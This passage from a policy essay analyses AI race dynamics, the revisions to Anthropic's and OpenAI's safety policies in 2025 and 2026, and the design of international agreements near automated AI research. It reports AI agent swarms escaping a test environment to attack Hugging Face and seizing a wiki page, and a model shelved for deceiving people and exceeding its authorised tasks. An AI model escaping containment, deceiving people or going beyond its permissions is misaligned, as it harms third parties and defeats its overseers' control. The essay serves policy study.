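*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that AI research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of 2027.

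Other forecasts concern general AI capabilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite two heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put human-level AI three to five years away. Jaffe and Sherburn ran the AI Futures Model with their own trend and the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

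| Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic | Full automation of AI research | By 2028 |
| METR's simple model | AI can do over 99% of AI research tasks | By 2032 |
| Todd's extrapolation | AI research close to full automation | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| Amodei | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Possibly as early as 2026 |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's assumptions | Superintelligence | Median mid-2030 |
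| AI Futures Model, with the TasteVal trend | Superintelligence | Median late 2028 |

An AI system could be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and still need people to choose its research problems, so the event Amodei describes could come years before full automation. The dates also differ in meaning, because "as early as 2026" is the earliest date in a range, while a median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

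Todd's extrapolation and METR's model give dates at least four years apart for almost the same event. Forecasts of the speedup have been wrong. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic. The heads of AI companies have a commercial reason to sound confident, but they have also seen models that the public has not.

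None of these forecasts gives a date for a jump in payoff. Forecasts of full automation of AI research come closest, but IFP notes that full automation might only continue the current trend in capabilities. Suppose one forecaster expects full automation in 2030 and superintelligence in 2045, while another expects both in 2030. They agree about when AI will take over the research but disagree about whether progress will then jump. A useful survey would ask the same people about both events, and about how far capabilities would advance in the year after full automation.

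### Whether any single level is decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI improves continuously, a decisive advantage may require a large lead over rivals rather than any particular level of capability. They think such a lead would be hard to obtain, partly because more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics may prevent a state from manufacturing them quickly.

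A rival could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and consider it very unlikely that quick fixes could raise them to level 4 or 5 within a few months.

The strongest reply is that a lead could grow faster than a rival can copy it. If AI systems accelerated their own development, the leader might have a much better model by the time the thief had the stolen one working. The thief would also need enough computing hardware to run the model as a research workforce, and Chan and colleagues' estimate of millions of AI researchers per company depends on that hardware. Theft therefore works best between rivals with similar amounts of hardware, and while each new generation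 takes months to train. Theft also affects the temptation to defect, because a state that expects to lose its model to spies gains less by crossing the threshold first. Better security at AI companies could therefore make a secret race more attractive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a rapid feedback loop might produce a large gap, but argue that it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would hold a decisive advantage. This risk is a good reason for a government not to want such a loop, but it does not make the increase in capability more gradual. A government that was confident of keeping control would still expect to gain a lot.

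Another reply is that some military effects may appear only above a certain level of capability, as in OpenAI's example of a planner that can see six decisions ahead instead of five. Cyber weapons also avoid the manufacturing problem because software can be copied immediately. There is some evidence that capabilities jump unevenly. Anthropic found Mythos 5 on trend in AI research, but the same June assessment reported that the model scored far ahead of the earlier Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. A state that tracked only research ability could have missed this jump in cyber skills.

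A jump in a test score is still far from power over a rival. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that the first Mythos model's gains might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute. If so, rivals could partly anticipate such jumps by watching for new data centres, whereas a jump caused by better algorithms would give them much less warning.

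The case against a single decisive capability level is fairly strong for conquest, which requires weapons and a way around nuclear deterrence. It is weaker for cyber operations and AI research, where a few months' lead might matter more.

### Whether a rival has already crossed

Companies use their best models internally before they release them, so public evidence lags behind. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August 2026, although Anthropic's figures suggested a new, faster trend.

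A foreign government would find it harder than METR did to judge how advanced Anthropic is, because METR had the company's cooperation. Lorica reports that even METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Anthropic said it redacted information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The details that best show how advanced a company is might therefore also help a rival catch up. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies improve their analysis of foreign AI development and find ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their help.

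An example shows why a government should keep the three unknowns separate. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that a threshold exists at a certain level, and a 20% chance that A has secretly reached that level. If these are independent, B should put the chance that A has crossed a real threshold at 10%. If new research then convinces everyone that the threshold is real, B's estimate doubles to 20%, even though A has done nothing new. If inspections instead led B to lower the chance that A had reached the level from 20% to 2%, B's overall estimate would fall to 1%, but B still would not know whether the threshold exists.

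## What AI companies and governments did in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI first wrote down how they would handle automated AI research when their models were still far from being able to do it. As the models improved, both companies had to apply those promises or rewrite them. A company safety policy resembles a restraint agreement in that it promises to hold back at a stated level of capability, although the company makes the promise to the public and can change it without asking a rival. The history of these policies therefore gives some evidence of what happens to such promises as a threshold gets closer.

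### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea with METR that year, explains that one aim was to give companies a strong reason to build certain protections quickly, because they would not be able to train their next model without them.

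Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The table lists the promises in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May.

| Threshold | What a model can do | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Security against theft by non-state attackers, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own |
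| Upper | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least enough security to stop theft by states, and probably a similar written case |

If Anthropic lacked the security required at the lower threshold, it would pause training on any model at least as capable as the one that required that security. But in a footnote, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

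By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to the lower threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. Anthropic still expects to show that its models will not commit sabotage, but says it cannot guarantee this. The remaining threshold for AI research resembles the old upper threshold and applies to a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In 2025 Anthropic promised to protect such a model against theft by states. It now recommends roughly that level of security to the whole industry, while its own plan is to pursue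 ambitious security research projects, monitor its AI development more closely and publish risk reports with outside review.

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

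So by its own account, Anthropic weakened its promise because it expected rivals to race, not because they had already overtaken it. The models of repeated restraint predict such early exits when players foresee a breakdown. But Anthropic may also have doubted that it could build the promised safeguards in time, whatever its rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about such limits is better than promises a company won't follow in practice. It also warns that other companies may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

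Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations, which depend on what its rivals are doing.

| Anthropic's situation near the threshold | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead, and no competitor will soon have a similar model | To delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at this level can make such a case | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it can |
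| A competitor at this level has weak safeguards | No delay |
| It lacks the information to tell | To use its best judgement |

If Anthropic led by four months but needed six to make its safety case, its promise to delay would lapse before the work was finished, because its rivals would have caught up. In several of the race models, rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are level, and Anthropic also promises least in that situation, unless all the others are careful. Both promises to delay also require strong evidence about competitors' unreleased models, which they have good reason to keep secret.

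Anthropic also kept adjusting the remaining threshold. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, its models cross the threshold if they become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

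Anthropic's threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools have restored the old pace. AI has then doubled the speed of research, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because progress is no faster than before. It reasons that a steady trend may well continue, and concedes that the threshold has been difficult to define.

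This probably describes a self-sustaining loop better than the earlier versions did. But Anthropic's stricter duties now begin only after it decides why progress sped up, and outsiders would struggle to check its answer.

Some of the 2026 changes made the policy stricter. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on the policy, the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports. Anthropic now also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its promises do not cover.

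### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first rules, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing only those at "high" or lower.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these rules in April 2025. A model now reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. OpenAI must then have strong security controls. The Critical threshold is full automation of AI research. The signs would be either a superhuman research agent or, for several months, models improving by a generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at that point until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

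*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the second sign would come too late, after about three years' worth of progress, since seven months at five times the old speed equals 35 months of progress. A superhuman research agent might trigger the halt sooner. The essay also objects that OpenAI certifies its own results and that no outside evaluator tested GPT-5.5, an earlier model, for self-improvement.

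Like Anthropic, OpenAI made provision for less careful rivals. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may reduce its own safeguards, provided it judges that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the other developer. These terms are narrower than Fortune (2025) reported, which was that OpenAI could release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. They still make OpenAI's minimum safeguards depend on the conduct of a less careful company.

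OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to shifts in the frontier landscape. At the time, OpenAI believed that even its best models were not yet capable of severe harm in biology or cybersecurity. A company may therefore want a way out of its promises even when it doesn't think a threshold is near.

The promise to halt faced its first real test in cybersecurity, where OpenAI had used the same wording. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused only the internal activities that did not meet its new security controls and let other work on the model continue.

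OpenAI's restrictions were still substantial. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models the company meant to deploy. The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

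By early September OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). It was the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. The release came about a month after OpenAI first announced its doubts. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether the August controls met the Critical standard for safeguards. Under the framework, an internal group advises on such questions, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

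### Calls for a slowdown, and actual delays

While the two companies were making their own promises more conditional, many people in the industry began to ask for joint restraint. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, counted nearly 1,400 signatures by mid-September.

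In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Days later Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

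On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, OpenAI announced that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Kahn reports that the company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was hoping for a slowdown while the company planned to come close, within 18 months, to the point where its own framework calls for a halt.

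In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

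On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would not release new frontier models to the general public until it had improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he proposed a law requiring outside testing and a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

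The training delay may have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone them by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7% of the six-week delay. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and other companies' work continue during the delay. The six weeks could still be valuable if Anthropic uses them to fix weaknesses that would be harder to fix later.

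The 14-day wait affects the feedback loop in AI research more directly. Suppose each new generation of models takes 90 days to build and only the newest model helps build the next one. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 16%, and a 60- to 90-day wait would lengthen it by 67 to 100%. The real effect would be smaller because the previous model can still be used during the wait.

The September call fits a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma equally well. In both games, companies do better under joint restraint than in a race, so even a company that intended to cheat would have a reason to call for restraint. A company's behavior after its rivals had actually slowed down would show which game they are in, but no such slowdown has happened yet.

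### Contacts between the United States and China

China's foreign ministry first responded to the September call by dismissing Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer. President Trump also showed no interest in a slowdown. Even so, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the two leaders' agenda before they met. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* saw distrust between the two governments as the main obstacle.

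After the September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke compares their accounts of that meeting in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America reported a further claim that month by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

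| When | What the two sides are supposed to have agreed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | US announcement |
| November | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Trump's account, without details |
| November | AI should always stay under human control | China's account |
| November | Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's account, which does not appear in any written statement released after the talks |

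The dialogue and the channel could help each government judge what the other is doing and keep either from mistaking an accident for an attack. But none of the four items limits how capable either country's AI may become. The November accounts do not contradict each other, but each government described the result in its own terms, so it is unclear whether they share any commitment beyond a general principle.

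Singer attributes Beijing's rejection of a slowdown partly to its fierce opposition to American attempts to contain China's economy. A state that is behind can easily see a proposed slowdown as a way to keep it there. In 1964, the Soviet Union had a similar reason to reject a freeze that would have preserved American superiority. Singer thinks China's position may change as its companies find more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

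If so, a laggard would become willing to negotiate only when its models were advanced enough to frighten it, and by then it might be close enough to the threshold to hope to cross it first. The leader might be more willing to negotiate earlier, while it has a lead to protect, but the laggard would then have little reason to accept its terms.

The leader has its own reason to hesitate, because the gap shrinks if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not. In the race models, close rivals can be the most tempted to take risks. Singer leaves open whether China would gain ground during an American slowdown or soon face similar choices about safety. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to copy American advances, in which case it would gain less from an American pause because it would have less to copy.

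### Why the companies held back

Fear of the technology explains OpenAI's conduct in August fairly well. Earlier that summer, a swarm of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It placed further restrictions on Astra as soon as its tests gave alarming results. One would expect this pattern if evidence of danger, rather than the general mood, had changed the company's mind. Anthropic's delay in November is harder to assess, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

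Fear does not always make companies hold back, though. Pachocki wrote that the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences. Kahn points out that this is circular, because the proposed answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. A frightened company may be more likely to push ahead if it thinks a rival is close.

Companies can also have commercial reasons to hold back. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even if it cared only about its customers. Having a replacement ready by November also limited OpenAI's losses. A slowdown that applies to everyone could also protect the companies already in front. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Protecting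 a lead could explain calls for legislation, but it explains OpenAI's August pause less well, because that pause slowed only OpenAI.

Pressure from outside and from staff probably also mattered, but its effect is hard to isolate. The employees' letter came about three weeks before OpenAI disclosed its pause and about six weeks before Amodei's call. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers and can't easily ignore more than a thousand signatures. But OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results in the same weeks, so the order of events alone is weak evidence of what caused what.

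Existing law explains little of this restraint. Leicht judged in September that Congress was unlikely to act in time, and noted that the president might even use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The antitrust risk gives companies a reason to delay on their own and avoid making promises to one another. The hope of shaping future laws may still influence what they propose.

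These promises may also require little sacrifice. A company gives up almost nothing by signing a letter or backing a call, and delaying dangerous capabilities by two or three days barely affects its position in the race. OpenAI's lost training time and extra computing costs are better evidence of sincerity. Even so, two weeks without one type of training is a small sacrifice compared with what a company would give up by stopping just short of automated AI research while its rivals continued. Fear seems to explain when OpenAI paused, but most of these steps were too small to show how much any company would give up near a threshold.

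### What would count as defection

Few of these promises are binding, so it is unclear what would count as breaking them. Leicht notes that the industry has not agreed on what a slower pace means, which could be a limit on capabilities, on computing power or on the share of resources that goes into new models instead of running existing ones. A company that delayed a large training run and used the idle computers for hundreds of small experiments would comply with some of these limits and violate others.

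Defection here means departing from a commitment in a way that wins an advantage, such as crossing a threshold without the promised safeguards, hiding the test results that would have required them, or redefining the threshold after learning privately that a model has met it. Openly revising a policy is not defection in itself, because Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved the right to change theirs. A lapse that wins no advantage is not defection either. For example, Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished a set of tests three days late, too short a delay to gain a lead. It also lengthened the permitted interval from three months to six.

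| Promise | A clear case of defection | A case that would be hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay in training | Secretly starting the run before January | Doing much of the same work in smaller runs |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Using the new model for capabilities research on the fifth day | Using it for safety research that also makes models more capable |
| Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead | Carrying on while privately certain of a large lead | Deciding that the lead is no longer significant |
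| OpenAI's promise to halt at a Critical threshold | Continuing although it has specified no adequate safeguards | Deciding that its existing controls are adequate |
| OpenAI's limit on matching careless rivals | Falling to a rival's level of protection | Relying on weak evidence about the rival's safeguards |

In most of the hard cases, the company itself decides whether it has kept its commitments. Amodei has suggested placing independent evaluators inside companies, with access to unreleased models and internal messages. Leicht considers this the most obvious way to check compliance. Without such access, outsiders depend on what a company chooses to disclose. In early September, evidence emerged that a second swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and Kahn reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the takeover.

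## Agreement terms meant to hold near a threshold

A treaty between states could set firmer terms than the promises of AI companies, and each term would reduce a particular part of the incentive to defect. Some terms would keep the parties far enough from the threshold that a defector could not cross it during its head start, or would shorten that head start. Others would make winning less valuable or punishment more severe.

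### Stopping well short

A trigger is an observable event or measurement at which an agreement's stricter duties begin. If the trigger is far enough below the threshold, a defector cannot cross the threshold before its rival responds. The gap between trigger and threshold has to allow for measurement error as well as the defector's head start.

Suppose the best estimate of the threshold is k = 50, but the true value could be as low as 46. Tests may understate the capability of existing systems by up to 2 units. A state working in secret gains one unit a month, and its rival takes five months to find out and respond.

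| Reason for the margin | Units |
|---|---|
| The threshold may be lower than the estimate | 4 |
| Tests may understate current capability | 2 |
| Head start during a five-month detection lag | 5 |
| Total | 11 |

The states should therefore stop at a measured level of 39. A state at that level might really be at 41, and five months of cheating would bring it only to 46. If negotiators allowed only for measurement error and stopped at 44, a cheating state could reach 51. If they allowed only for the head start and stopped at 45, a state might really be at 47, beyond the threshold even without cheating.

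If each unit of capability adds $10 billion a year to a country's income, keeping a margin by stopping at 39 instead of 50 costs each country $110 billion a year. Inspections that cut the detection lag from five months to two would save $30 billion of that, which is one way to judge how much they are worth.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wide margin. Its draft treaty, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what developers had already used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They cite the Washington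 Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels.

Better algorithms can use up such a margin. The computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year, so a tenfold margin would last roughly two years if research continued. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold on its own. The draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as large training runs.

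Governments may see a margin based on such rough estimates as arbitrary and bargain it down to the best guess. Players in the Australian experiment on uncertain thresholds similarly aimed for the middle of the range. The usual response is to start with a strict limit and relax it as evidence improves, because by the time a limit proves too loose, someone may already have crossed the threshold.

The objection that the time for a wide margin may have passed is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues stress that a halt must come before anyone trains an AI that can do much of AI research. After that, a treaty would also have to control how people use existing models, which requires more intrusive measures. They wrote this in November 2025, and a year later METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, so part of the margin may already be gone.

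### Faster detection

Quicker detection shortens the head start. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much monitoring an agreement needs and whether states would pay for it. A leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause for 36 months. If the follower cheats, the leader must find out and restart before the follower catches up. In the main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each state, a race is worth 1, and cheating that the rival does not answer in time is worth 3.2. A cheat who is discovered in time ends up in a race. If d is the chance of timely discovery, cheating is therefore worth

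3.2(1 − d) + d.

This is less than 2.5 if d is above about 32%.

Keeping d that high gets harder as the pause goes on. Both states keep adding computing power without improving their AI, so a secret programme that starts later would catch up faster, and the leader needs more intensive monitoring to discover it in time.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, for each state |
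|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

Each state gains 1.5 from the agreement, so neither will pay for enough monitoring after about month 19. A freeze on capability therefore keeps the temptation to cheat steady only if it also stops the growth of computing power. In the margin example, if extra hardware doubled the speed of secret work, five months of cheating would gain ten units instead of five, and the margin would have to grow from 11 units to 16.

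Halving the cost of monitoring would extend Gan's agreement to about month 32, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. The agreement would last only until about month 11 if the leader needed two months to restart its programme. A state that lets its laboratories run down during a pause, as the United States let its nuclear test sites run down before 1961, therefore makes the pause harder to sustain.

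Gan's payoffs are illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. Deterrence of this kind can also be weak. At 32%, cheating is a bad bet on average, but a state that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. Cutting a cheater's chance of success to 5% at the start of the pause would require each state to spend about 6.7 on monitoring, more than four times what the agreement is worth to it.

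Monitoring in practice might be cheaper or more effective. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing inspectors inside laboratories and data centres, where they could question staff and examine the hardware. It compares hiding a large training run from these inspectors to taking off without air-traffic control noticing.

Inspectors can watch only the sites they know about, so the MIRI draft also limits what a hidden site could do. States must put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100 processors in a declared facility. A run of 10²² operations takes about a week on 16 H100s, so a run at the banned level of 10²⁴ would take nearly two years. To finish sooner, a cheat would have to secretly link many small groups of chips, which the draft forbids.

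### Rules built into chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares two ways an agreement could use the special processors described earlier. In a verification-based agreement, the processors only verify what the chips are doing, and states retaliate by other means if someone breaks the rules. In a rule-enforcing agreement, the processors block forbidden computations, and all or most members must sign any change to the rules. No state could then leave suddenly, though one with its own chip industry could gradually build unrestricted chips.

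A verification-based agreement can collapse suddenly because each state keeps large amounts of computing power that it could immediately turn to forbidden work. The race would then resume at high speed. But the same computing power lets the other side respond immediately, which limits what the first defector gains.

Built-in rules remove that protection if they fail on one side. A state that finds a flaw could unlock its own chips while its rival's stay locked, and could refuse to sign the update that would release them. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable, as long as it works well enough to control the risks.

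The simple detection-lag formula used earlier gives a defector 12 months from the threshold a 54% chance of winning if its rival responds in one month. If the rival needs six months to unlock its chips, the chance rises to 75%, just above the level at which defecting is worthwhile in Aarne and Petrie's example. But the defector must first find a flaw it can exploit on many chips, and it may never find one.

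Aarne and Petrie think built-in rules would be better in only one case, when a very short burst of cheating could bring a decisive advantage and retaliation would come too late. With almost continuous monitoring, the burst would have to succeed within hours, which they considered implausible in 2025. This exception matters more as AI research speeds up, so built-in rules could become the better choice as the threshold approaches.

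A chip also cannot easily detect a dangerous computation, because the danger often depends on how people use the result. A practical compromise would be for chips to block the largest training runs while inspectors judge the rest.

### Smaller prizes and the problem of second place

States have less reason to cheat if winning the AI race brings less advantage. Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. They think a race could give the winner unassailable military dominance, and the country in second place could face annihilation if war broke out. If both countries owned the leading system, neither would have to fear that the other would use it alone.

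A more limited option is to guarantee the laggard's position. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a guarantee of sovereignty from a guarantee that preserves the balance of power. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader could keep advancing but would promise not to build anything that undermined its rival's nuclear deterrent. Leaders would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, but it covers only weapons that people can foresee. By the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, the laggard might be too far behind to bargain. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect laggards to push for a balance of power while they still have economic and military leverage.

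*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Gan's model gives some support to this view. If the follower expects half of the strategic control whether it races or keeps the agreement, the agreement can last about 19 months. It can last 11 months if the follower expects 45%, and three months if it expects 40%. A follower with a smaller share has less to protect and more to gain by breaking out.

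In Gan's model, however, equal rivals have less time to respond to each other's cheating. If a six-month lead is decisive between equals, their agreement can never start, and if a 12-month lead is needed, the agreement lasts about a year. Sharing technology could therefore weaken the motive to cheat while making it easier to cheat successfully. A joint laboratory avoids some of this danger if both countries close their own frontier projects, but each would have to trust that the other had done so.

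A promise to share benefits later also has the commitment problem described earlier, so sharing control from the start is safer.

Salib also argues that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to bring China into a mutual deal. Throttling would make a race less attractive to China rather than making the agreement more attractive. Restricting advanced chips would be an obvious way to do this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that Washington could sell China a limited number of Nvidia's H200 chips and use each shipment as leverage.

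Threatening to withhold chips from China may provide little leverage if China is reluctant to buy them. According to The Washington Times, the United States lifted its ban on H200 sales in January 2026, but the commerce secretary later testified that no sale was final and that China's own policy was an obstacle. In early December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described Washington as still choosing between bargaining with its technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and considered a middle path more likely.

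Pressure can also backfire, because a state that expects chip restrictions to push it into permanent decline has a reason to race harder or attack before it falls behind. But a slower follower gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. The threat is most useful if China believes the restrictions will end once it agrees to a deal and complies.

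### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close to it. Sabotage lowers a defector's chance of finishing without requiring the rival to win a race.

The lack of such a requirement matters because a threat to resume racing may not be believable. In Gan's most dangerous scenario, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so the leader would rather stay paused than resume racing if the follower broke out. No amount of monitoring can then deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and after about six months the leader's threat becomes credible. The agreement can hold from then until about month 10, when monitoring becomes too expensive. A state that could disable its rival's data centres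 would not have to choose between staying paused and racing.

Critics of deterrence by sabotage ask what observable event would cause a state to act. AI capability may grow through many small steps, none of which looks worth a war. If the warning is vague, a state may also attack an innocent project.

One option is to agree on warning signs in advance. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) suggests several, including a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, unusual growth in computing use, and increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests. Specified kinds of development would slow or stop when the signs show that danger is growing faster than safeguards. Wagman intends the signs to trigger these limits, but they could also reduce confusion about when punishment becomes likely.

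Only the growth in computing power is fairly easy to see from outside, and an outsider relying on it alone might mistake ordinary commercial expansion for a rush to the threshold.

Under the MIRI draft, a state would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, it could use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb facilities if it had credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence or was about to. It would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. These terms could keep a limited attack on a small country from escalating, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to honour that promise after an attack on its own territory.

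### Triggers, review dates and exits

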